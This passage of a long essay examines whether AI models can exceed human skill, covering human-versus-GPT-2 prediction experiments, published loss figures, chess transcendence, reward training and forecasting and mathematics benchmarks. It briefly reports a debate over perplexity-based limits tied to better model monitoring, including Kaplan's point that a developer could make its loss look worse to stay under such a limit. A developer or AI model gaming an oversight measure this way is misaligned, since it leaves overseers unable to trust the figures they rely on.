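Here y is the correct token, and the sum runs over the n alternatives x that were drawn. r(x, y) is the person's estimate of how many times as likely x is as y, and g(x) is the probability GPT-2 small assigns to x.

The experiment had 54 participants, who could earn $15 for 120 rounds. In each round they saw up to 120 tokens of text and two candidates for the next token, one from the original text and one from GPT-2 small. They then estimated the probability that the first candidate was the real one, choosing from 11 options ranging from 1% to 99%. Nineteen people completed a set of 40 questions and 11 completed a set of 80, giving 1,640 comparisons in total.

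A player could score well by learning to recognise GPT-2's style instead of judging which token was more likely. A player who thought GPT-2 wrote exactly like a person would have to answer 50% every time, however unequal the two tokens seemed. To prevent both problems, the scoring weighted the two outcomes differently. A player who put probability p on token x scored g(x) log p if x was the real one, and g(y) log(1 − p) if y was. The chance that x is real and y came from GPT-2 is proportional to h(x)g(y), and the chance of the reverse is proportional to h(y)g(x). After weighting, both outcomes have the same factor g(x)g(y), which cancels. The best answer is then h(x)/(h(x) + h(y)), whatever the player believes about GPT-2.

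People had a higher perplexity than GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. The differences between people and the language models were much larger than half a bit per token, which alone would make perplexity about 1.4 times as high. The result held when the researchers left out random halves of the participants, and when they kept only the 84 of 120 questions whose right answer was a whole word.

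The method assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to a given text, which is false, and that people play the scoring game optimally, which Shlegeris and colleagues call questionable. Some players found the scoring hard to understand. The estimate is also biased in people's favour, because with so few alternatives per question, the method tends to miss the rare ones that would raise the perplexity most. In a check on models of known perplexity, the estimates were up to half a bit too low.

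The 11 fixed answers work against people, perhaps more strongly. Suppose GPT-2 small generates a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the player finds it absurd. The player can choose at most 99% for the other candidate, which counts as a ratio of 1/99. If there are 10 alternatives, this one adds (1/99)/0.0001/10 = 10.1 to the formula's denominator, so the player's estimated probability for the right token can't exceed about 10%. If the player could have answered "100,000 to 1", the estimate would have lost almost nothing.

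The researchers applied the same rounding to the models. When they made the rounding coarser, the models' perplexity rose a good deal and people's hardly changed, which suggests that the human answers weren't precise to begin with. Shlegeris and colleagues acknowledge that part of the high human perplexity must come from people being bad at stating probabilities. The second experiment is therefore good evidence that people are worse than a small model at giving calibrated probabilities for tokens, but it doesn't reliably measure human perplexity. The guessing game, in which people didn't have to state probabilities, also indicated that people are worse predictors, so that conclusion doesn't depend on the second experiment.

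### Why good predictors were poor writers

People are bad at predicting text, even though they write it, because a writer has information that a predictor lacks. A nurse who writes that a patient's temperature is 38.4 degrees has just read it off a thermometer, while a predictor has to guess it from the rest of the notes. Across a large collection of web pages, the predictor also has to anticipate what chemists, football fans and people selling used cars will write, a range no single writer has to cover. The best possible score on this task is therefore far better than any author could reach by guessing, and it depends on how much the earlier text reveals about the later text.

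This result shows that human performance doesn't limit scores on this test, but not that GPT-2 was superhuman in any broader sense. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that people wrote more coherent text than GPT-2 did, and that writing is a very different task from predicting the next word. A person can write a coherent sentence by finding one reasonable continuation, whereas a model needs the probabilities of all of them to predict well. The model also uses part of its limited capacity on patterns that don't affect whether the text makes sense.

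A model can predict better than a person on average and still do much worse on the few tokens that require reasoning. Suppose that one token in every 100 depends on following an argument, such as the result of a calculation. A person gives the right result a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit, while a model gives it 1/64, for a loss of 6 bits. On each of the other 99 tokens, the model's loss is 0.2 bits lower than the person's. The model is then ahead by (99 × 0.2 − 5)/100 ≈ 0.15 bits per token, although it almost never gets the calculation right. A reader would notice the wrong result but not the small advantages on the other tokens.

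Lower loss can still bring new abilities. Once a model has learned spelling, grammar and common facts, more and more of its remaining loss comes from tokens such as the result of a calculation, and it can reduce that loss only by getting better at predicting those tokens.

### Loss figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies rarely publish the loss of their best models, but OpenAI did in November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The essay reports log-perplexity, or average loss, on text the models had not trained on. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics.

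If these are natural logarithms, as is usual in the field, the perplexities are 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. These figures can't show how far today's models are ahead of people at prediction, because the test text is OpenAI's internal code and nobody has measured people on it. Code is much more repetitive than web pages, since brackets have to close and the same names recur. GPT-J's perplexity on held-back text from the Pile was 12.5, and much of the difference between that and 2.7 probably comes from the text. The companies' figures are also per token, while Shannon's are per letter.

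They also can't show how much room is left, because the entropy of the code is unknown. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of the avoidable loss if the entropy were 0.60, but a quarter if it were 0.30. Pachocki expects progress in perplexity to slow as models approach this floor, with each small gain corresponding to a larger gain in intelligence. So far, progress has sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data and finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

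However, the loss barely changed during some years of great progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, observes that it differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Most of the gains in OpenAI's models between the two came from later stages of training, especially the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models. Pachocki acknowledges in his essay that perplexity misses such gains, because reasoning step by step makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity.

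Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made that gap a main objection in his December 4 reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pachocki had proposed that companies agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, that they would not cross until they could monitor their models better. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. The reply compares loss with Anthropic's own version of a capability index. The table gives the figures as reported in 机器之心's Chinese account of the reply, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

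| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the Claude losses are lower only because each company uses its own data and units. Comparisons within a company are still informative. GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. That is more than twice the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so GPT-4.5 would have reached a limit on loss before o3 did.

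Kaplan concludes that loss indicates roughly the least a model can do, and not the most. The index is Anthropic's own, and the company tested its models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's in their public one, but this can't explain differences among OpenAI's models. The figures also weaken the argument that training on human text limits ability, since the gains from GPT-4o to o3 came mostly from training that rewards results. (Imitation alone need not limit skill either, as a model trained on chess games shows in the next section.)

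Kaplan also objects to the proposed limit. A developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing how training ends, because customers don't pay for low loss. A cap might also lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Pachocki and Kaplan agree that two models can be equally good at predicting text and differ greatly in what else they can do.

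Pachocki treats falling loss as the main source of surprising new abilities, and the mathematical results did appear soon after a large fall. Mowshowitz objects that almost everything about these models was improving at the same time, so the timing alone doesn't establish the cause. According to 机器之心, METR's analysis found that the rise in the capability index had not accelerated as much as the fall in loss in 2026. This is only weak evidence against Pachocki, because the same fall in loss doesn't always correspond to the same gain on the index. When loss is near its lower limit, a small fall may bring a larger gain in capability than a large fall did in 2023.

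## Chess transcripts: a model that outplays the players it learned from

The imitation argument from the first section, that a model trained to copy people can't surpass them, is strongest in an idealised case. Suppose a model trains on unlimited examples of experts answering questions and can learn any pattern in them. Its loss is lowest when it gives each answer the same probability that the experts do. Asking this model a question is like asking an expert chosen at random, so on average it will do no better than the best expert.

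Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved this result. They also trained chess models that outplayed everyone whose games they had learned from.

### What the proof assumes

Transcendence is the case in which a model trained on the outputs of several experts outperforms the best of them. Zhang and colleagues measure performance by a reward, which is a number for each answer, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If R(f) is the average reward of f on the test questions, a model m transcends the experts f₁ to fₖ when:

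R(m) > max R(fᵢ)

A model that imitates the experts exactly gives each answer the average of their probabilities. If three experts give the right answer 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, the model gives it 70% of the time. The same is true of rewards:

R(m) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ)

An average can't be higher than the largest number in it, so exact imitation never leads to transcendence.

The proof is correct, but it assumes that the model gives each answer as often as the experts do, and that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. Neither assumption has to hold for a language model, because its users can change how it chooses among possible answers, and people on the web write more about some subjects than others.

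### Temperature

When a language model writes, a program draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Temperature, τ, changes those probabilities before the draw. The program usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose that in one chess position, players pick the best move half the time and each of five worse moves 10% of the time. If the best move earns 1 point and the others earn nothing, each player averages 0.5 points, and so does a model that copies them exactly, at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of the best move to 0.5²/(0.5² + 5 × 0.1²) = 83%, and lowering it to 0.25 raises it above 99%. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely move and averages close to 1 point.

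The players' games already showed which move was best, though no player chose it every time, so lowering the temperature doesn't teach the model anything new. It works like the majority vote in the first section, with the players as voters. It works even with a single player's games if that player's mistakes are random.

Sampling at low temperature fails when most players make the same mistake. Suppose six players in ten take a pawn that is bait, and the other four play the best move. An exact copy of the group scores 0.4. A model at low temperature always takes the pawn and scores 0, which is worse than the average player. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature leads to transcendence exactly when always giving the most likely answer would beat the best expert.

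Low temperature can also combine the knowledge of specialists. Suppose ten specialists each know a different tenth of the questions on a test and guess among four options on the rest, so each scores 32.5%. On any question, the right option gets 32.5% of their answers and each wrong option gets 22.5%, so a model that always gives the most likely answer scores 100%. But suppose the nine who don't know the answer choose one wrong option 40% of the time and each of the other three options, including the right one, 20% of the time. Then that wrong option gets 36% of the answers and the right one gets 28%, so the model answers wrongly.

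### The chess models

Zhang and colleagues took their data from about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess in 2023. They trained three models with 50 million parameters each, one only on games by players rated up to 1000, one with a limit of 1300 and one with a limit of 1500. Each game was a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the models learned to predict the next character. They received no board positions, rules or player ratings.

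To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three levels of difficulty. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although the first model's rating is given as closer to 1450 in one passage of the paper. At higher temperatures their advantage disappeared, as the theory predicts. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players at any temperature.

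By the usual rating formula, a player with a 450-point advantage should score about 93% of the points, counting a draw as half. The ratings of the Stockfish levels are estimates with margins of about 45 to 60 points, which are too small to explain a gap this large. The model trained on players up to 1300 has a smaller lead, so its result is less certain.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. The researchers took 100 games played at low temperature by the model trained on the weakest players, and compared its moves with the moves it would have made at a temperature of 1. Low temperature raised its chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they make a serious mistake, and that different players make different mistakes. The model still chose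 Stockfish's top move only 30% of the time, up from 23%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They measured how widely players' moves varied in positions that occur often in the games. The moves varied most in the data for players rated up to 1000 and least in the data for players rated up to 1500. They suggest that a 1000 player may resemble a 1500 player who makes extra random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who does the same. Better players may also share more of their remaining mistakes, and a vote can't remove shared mistakes.

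This explanation is plausible, but three models are too few to confirm it. None of them got far above 1500, so 1500 may be about as well as a model of this size can play without seeing the board. A larger model trained on the same games would help tell the two explanations apart.

The result shows that a model trained to imitate players can outplay them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show imitation can produce new ideas. Low temperature removes mistakes, leaving moves that many players would already have considered.

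### Experts who each know a fifth of the facts

Natalie Abreu and colleagues tested the same idea on factual knowledge in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They describe three ways for a model to outperform its sources. In denoising, the sources' independent mistakes cancel out. In selection, the model follows whoever knows the subject. In generalisation, it combines facts from several sources, none of which knew them all.

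The researchers took the structure of a real collection of facts and replaced the names with fictional ones, so that no model could know the answers in advance. They then simulated experts, each with a mixture of true and false beliefs, and had them write paragraphs of simple sentences about people, places and other things. They trained GPT-2 on these paragraphs and had it complete sentences that were missing the final name.

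In the denoising experiment, each expert knew 20% of the facts and had an independently chosen false belief about each remaining fact. After training on 100 such experts, the model answered over 80% of the questions correctly at low temperature, but at a temperature of 1 its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts.

About 20 of the 100 experts know any given fact, and the other 80 spread their wrong answers over many names, so the right answer is usually the most common. If there were only five possible answers, each would get about 20 votes, and the vote wouldn't identify the right one. The number of experts also matters, because with only ten, there would be no expert who knew the answer for about 11% of the facts (0.8¹⁰), and only one who knew it for many others.

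Real people's misconceptions are often not independent, which makes selection more relevant to the web. Suppose a lawyer and a chemist are each always right about their own field and always wrong about the other's. On a test split equally between the two fields, each scores 50%. If each writes 90% of the text about their own field, a model that copies the text exactly scores 90%, even at a temperature of 1. Zhang and colleagues' proof doesn't apply here because the experts aren't equally likely to answer each question.

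In Abreu and colleagues' version, each simulated expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew. It fell as they wrote more about what they didn't know. On the real web, selection should work better for subjects that few outsiders write about, such as organic chemistry, than for subjects that many do, such as diets.

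Generalisation was harder, as the researchers found when they asked questions that required two facts from different experts. For example, a question might ask who leads the country where someone was born, when one expert knows the birthplace and another knows the leader. A larger, billion-parameter model had learned nearly all the individual facts. It answered 34% of the combined questions, while simple guessing strategies reached 20%. Rephrasing the training sentences in various ways raised the model's score to 37%.

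When the model wrote out the intermediate step, its accuracy rose to over 60%. Naming the country first splits a question no expert could answer into two, each of which some expert could answer. A person who had read everything could find many useful answers this way without any new skill. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories don't cover the discovery of new skills.

### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

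Another problem with the imitation argument is that a predictor often has to work out what the writer already knew. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the list could pick 83 and 97 and multiply them. To predict what follows "8,051", a model has to factor it, which becomes extremely hard as the primes get longer.

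Yudkowsky also points out that people may spend days revising an essay that a model has to predict one token at a time. Predicting human mistakes takes skill too. An actress who knows exactly which mistakes a character would make is not prone to those mistakes herself.

Training on text prediction therefore continues to reward improvement after a model passes human level, which fits the previous section's finding that even small models predict text better than people. Yudkowsky goes further and calls it a mathematical truth that the training task is harder than being a human. Commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* object that this compares two tasks without specifying how well either must be done. A more intelligent person would also be better at being human, they argue, and predicting text slightly better than chance is easy. They add that the best possible score on a task is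 weak evidence of what a particular model will achieve.

These objections don't refute the narrower claim that human ability isn't enough to predict human text perfectly. But a model may not use what it has learned when it writes. A model that could factor large numbers would still write wrong answers when continuing a child's homework, because wrong answers are the most likely continuation. Sampling at low temperature won't help if the child's mistake is predictable. Zhang and colleagues mention the Decision Transformer, which learns from records of behaviour and its results. It can sometimes produce a better result than any in its data when asked for one. The more common solution is to train the model on rewards.

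### Training on rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a model on rewards, making it more likely to repeat whatever scored well. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, with wins and losses as the reward, and became far stronger than any human player. According to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), it found new strategies that changed how people play both games. David Silver led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning.

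Most writing can't be scored as a win or a loss, so developers used human preferences instead. In 2020 OpenAI trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. People compared pairs of summaries, a second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward for the first. Judges then preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones, which is possible because people can often recognise a better summary than they would write.

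Silver and Sutton think human data does impose a limit. They argue that imitating people can make a model competent in many fields but probably not superhuman across important ones, because human data can't contain theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered. For example, a model trained on human reasoning from 1,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in religious terms. People got beyond such explanations by making predictions and testing them, and a model would have to do the same.

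Silver and Sutton argue that human judges set a limit too, since a model can't learn a better strategy if the judges fail to see its value. As the summaries show, this limit is higher than the judges' own performance. Silver and Sutton therefore want rewards that measure consequences, such as exam results for a tutoring system or the strength of a new material. Their example from mathematics is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more, using a proof checker to identify the valid ones.

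Their argument is about what human data can do alone, so it is compatible with the chess result. A model can play better than every player in its data and still play far worse than AlphaZero. Their claim that progress from human data was "demonstrably slowing" looks weaker now, because the loss of leading models has fallen much faster since early 2026, as the previous section described. Text written by models may account for part of that faster fall.

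### Does reward training add ability?

Developers train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers that a program can check, such as a calculation or code that passes tests. In a common method, the model attempts a problem several times, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Training then scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the successful ones score +1.73 and the others −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to repeat what worked. If all eight fail, every attempt scores zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

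This suggests that such training can only reinforce what the model already does occasionally. Researchers test the idea with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training only makes rare successes more frequent, it should raise pass@1 but not pass@256.

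*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained on rewards did better on the first attempt, but the base models (the same models before that training) overtook them when both had many attempts. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead after 128 attempts. In the more recent *What Broke & Why*, reward training made a model more reliable but less varied. The share of problems it solved in a single attempt rose by 2.1 points, while the share it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

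*The Invisible Leash* (2025) also concludes that current methods mostly preserve the range of problems a model can solve. It cites a finding that some models improve even when their rewards are noisy or unrelated to the right answer. Such rewards can't teach mathematics, so in those cases training must have brought out something the model had already learned.

One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if the reasoning is also correct, and finds that reward training then helps at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had already checked for this problem by reading the base model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved. They found valid reasoning for 24 of them. Lucky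 guesses also can't explain the programming results, because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by chance. They probably explain part, but not all, of the pattern on hard mathematics.

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) describes a controlled experiment that shows how a model can improve greatly without learning a new method. The experiment used arithmetic puzzles with invented symbols for the numbers. Some puzzles ask for the result of several steps, which is easier to find by working forwards. Others give the result and ask for the starting number, which is easier to find by working backwards. Models that had seen only one method in worked examples levelled off at about 50% or 60% during reward training. A model that had seen both methods, chosen at random, learned which to use and reached at least 95%. No new method appeared in any of the runs.

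### Problems the base model never solves

The strongest evidence that reward training can add ability comes from problems the base model always fails. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) turned an old computer game about sorting robots into a new programming language, so that no model could have seen solutions in it. On one type of puzzle, a 4-billion-parameter model solved no problems, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reward training failed, as expected, because every attempt scored zero.

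The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps of training, when the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. They switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. Little changed for about 450 steps, and then the success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%, including on puzzles that weren't in the training set. But in separate tests, models trained this way still did badly on problems that required a qualitatively different approach.

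Partial credit matters because it lets the model learn before its first success. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect on a task about film quotations, where detailed rewards raised the rate of the target response from about 0.5% to nearly 50%. This is weaker evidence of new ability, because a model with a 0.5% success rate already has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts.

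A few examples can serve the same purpose as partial credit. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for problems at the edge of what a model could solve in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on worked solutions to 20 such problems, then resumed training with rewards. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points across five models, whereas with rewards alone it fell by 0.5 points. The additional ability came partly from the worked solutions, so the result doesn't show that rewards are enough. Yue and colleagues had also found that a model can gain new ability by imitating a stronger one.

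The results also differ between answering a question directly and using tools. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained one copy of a model on 200 expert demonstrations of searching for information. They trained another copy on the same 200 problems by rewarding correct answers. The table shows how many of 100 test questions each version answered correctly at least once in 64 attempts.

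| Type of question | Base model | Trained on demonstrations | Trained on rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without searching | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Across the two kinds of search question, reward training gained ten questions and lost two. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. This is modest evidence, and differences of this size may be partly noise, since one version gained 5 points in mathematics although neither had trained on it. The more interesting contrast is in the last row, where the version trained on rewards answered nine questions that the version trained on demonstrations missed, and the reverse happened only once. Here, training on expert demonstrations made the model worse than it had been, while training on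 rewards did not.

*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect for another search agent, which did better in two attempts after reward training than its base model did in 16. This doesn't settle whether training enabled the agent to solve new problems, because more reliable success on problems the base model could already solve could produce the same result. For example, if training raised the chance of solving a problem from 5% to 40% per attempt, the trained model would solve it within two attempts 64% of the time, and the base model would solve it within 16 attempts 56% of the time.

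### New skills from old ones

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new skill. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught a model some invented operations on strings of letters, then trained it with rewards. The model did not learn to combine operations when it practised only single ones, but when it practised simple combinations, it also learned longer ones. This skill transferred to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) likewise argues that reward training makes long solutions possible by improving steps a model can already do.

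This can seem to support either side's theory, because a model can be capable of every step in a solution before training and still almost never complete it. Suppose a solution has 30 steps and a base model gets each one right 70% of the time. It completes the whole solution about once in 44,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly fail. If training raises the success rate on each step to 99%, the model solves the problem 74% of the time.

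A base model's limits also differ from a person's. Even if rewards only bring out what a model can already do once in 256 attempts, that model has learned from many people, and its rare successes may include solutions that no single person would find. Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on problems with known answers. Testing whether a model has gone beyond what people have worked out requires problems that nobody has solved, such as those in the next section.

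## Experiments, forecasts and open mathematics: answers that do not depend on human skill

If the answer to a question comes from an experiment, a later event or a proof, people's answers can be wrong by the same standard as a model's. A model can then get credit for an answer that no person had.

### Predicting what an experiment found

BrainBench tests whether someone can tell what a neuroscience study found from a description of how it was done. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took 200 abstracts from the 2023 volume of the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each with the same background and methods but a different result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or changing "decreases" to "increases". The test-taker sees both versions and picks the real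 one, so guessing scores 50%.

The researchers calculated each model's perplexity on both versions and took the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice, instead of asking for a written answer. The models averaged 81.4%, and 171 human experts, mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff, averaged 63.4%. Neuroscience is a wide field, so many of these experts were answering outside their speciality. When the researchers counted only the answers from people whose self-rated expertise on that question was in the top fifth, the human score rose to 66.2%. Every model, including some with only 7 billion parameters, scored above the human average. On 200 questions, a score of 81.4% has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the 18-point gap is too large to be due to chance.

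A group of experts might have done as well as the models. If each expert had a 63.4% chance of being right on each question and their errors were independent, a majority vote of eleven experts would be right 82% of the time. Nobody ran such a vote, and real experts probably share some errors.

The abstracts were already public, so the models might have memorised them. To check, Luo and colleagues compared how far an ordinary compression program could shrink each abstract with how well a model predicted it. If a model easily predicts text that is hard to compress, it has probably memorised that text. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern and the BrainBench abstracts did not. But articles known to be in one model's training data didn't show it either, so the check can detect word-for-word memorisation but not whether a model has seen an article. The researchers also trained a small model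 from scratch on published neuroscience, without preprints or any of the test items. That model also outscored the experts, which is better evidence against memorisation.

A model might also detect which abstract was edited instead of predicting the result. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed, so awkward wording in those sentences can't be the main clue. A false result may still fit less well with the rest of the abstract, because the researchers wrote the opening after they knew the real result. People saw the same clues, so the comparison is fair, but a model might do worse at predicting an experiment nobody has run.

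Models and experts seem to solve the task differently. The correlation between how hard people and models found each question was only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also did very well on BrainBench.

### Forecasts of future events

A model cannot have memorised an answer that nobody knows yet. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses only questions about future events. Some come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and a program generates the others from databases of figures such as share prices. The human baseline comes from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

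A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event probability q, the score is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, so lower is better. If the true probability is p, the expected score is:

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The second term is zero when the forecast equals the true probability. No forecast can reduce the first term, so even a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average for an event with a 70% chance. As with the entropy of text, the limit depends on how predictable the outcome is, not on how well people predict it.

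ForecastBench now converts Brier scores to a scale on which always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains. The original paper, *ForecastBench* (2024), found that superforecasters outperformed every model. By July 6, 2026, the gap was beginning to close, according to the company Lightning Rod.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports results from later that month. The best system, from Cassi AI, uses several models that search for news, make separate forecasts and combine them. A test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so a gap this large would often arise by chance between equally good forecasters. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.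 As with the claims of human parity in translation, failing to detect a difference does not prove that there is none.

The superforecasters' predictions also date from 2024, and a statistical adjustment makes them comparable with forecasts on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the models were competing against people who had stopped taking part two years earlier. Good Judgment employs superforecasters, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

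Dominus (2026) raises a more serious problem with the market questions. Forecasters see the current market price, which is a good forecast, so anyone can do well by copying it. Of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by August 11, 442 had scored worse than the price. None had beaten it by more than luck could explain, given how many forecasters were tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Their ranking on market questions is therefore weak evidence of which has better judgement.

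The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having ten professional forecasters take part in each season of its contest. The table gives the average score per question of the best bots (automated forecasters), combined as a team, relative to the professionals' team. The figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Season | Bots' score relative to professionals | Professionals significantly ahead? |
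|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The teams were practically level in summer 2026, but four of the ten human professionals still ranked above every bot. Using more bots did not help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

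Bots did better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. On September 5, 2026, an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winner, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only four months. Human forecasters also increasingly use AI for research, so their scores no longer measure unaided human ability.

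A tie could mean that human skill limits the systems, that the systems are still improving and will soon overtake human forecasters, or that both are approaching the limit of what anyone can know about the next few months. Weather forecasts, for instance, become useless after about 15 days because the atmosphere is chaotic. Two seasons of close results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and nobody knows how far the best forecasters are from the limit.

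### FrontierMath

Mathematics has no such unavoidable uncertainty. FrontierMath, which Epoch AI launched in late 2024 with funding from OpenAI, consists of unpublished problems by professional mathematicians. Its first three tiers have about 300 problems, from undergraduate level upwards. Tier 4 has 50, each meant as a short research project. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by a contributor to Tier 4, explains that every answer had to be one exact number of about 20 digits or more. A program can check such an answer instantly, and the chance of guessing it at random is about 1 in 10²⁰.

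A correct number doesn't prove that the reasoning was correct. A model might calculate a few small cases, notice a pattern and apply it to the large case without proving that the pattern holds. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) makes a similar objection to mathematical benchmarks in general. Still, the model has found an answer that takes a specialist hours or days to work out.

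The human baseline for FrontierMath came from a contest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on March 30, 2025. About forty strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts worked in eight teams of four or five, with internet access. Each person received $150, and the best shared $10,000, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition*. The teams had four and a half hours for 23 questions, or less than 12 minutes per question. OpenAI's o4-mini outscored the average team but not all the teams combined, according to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* The contest therefore measured what small teams can do in four and a half hours, and the same people could do far more in a month.

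The contest took place before Tier 4 existed, so it provides no baseline for those problems. Each author knew the answer to their own problem, so together the authors would score 100%, apart from any mistakes, and no model could outscore them. But probably no single author could solve all 50.

*FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the best model scored 6.3% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and most leading models scored zero, though other reports put the best score at about 5%. Epoch AI thought that some of the problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades. By May 2026, a system described in *AI co-mathematician* (2026) had solved 23 of the 48 problems that were not public samples, or 48%, but it had no limit on computing time, unlike models in the usual tests. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% (ASCII.jp, *OpenAI「GPT-6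 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*). Later that month, it solved the only Tier 4 problem that no AI had yet solved (henry, 2026, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*).

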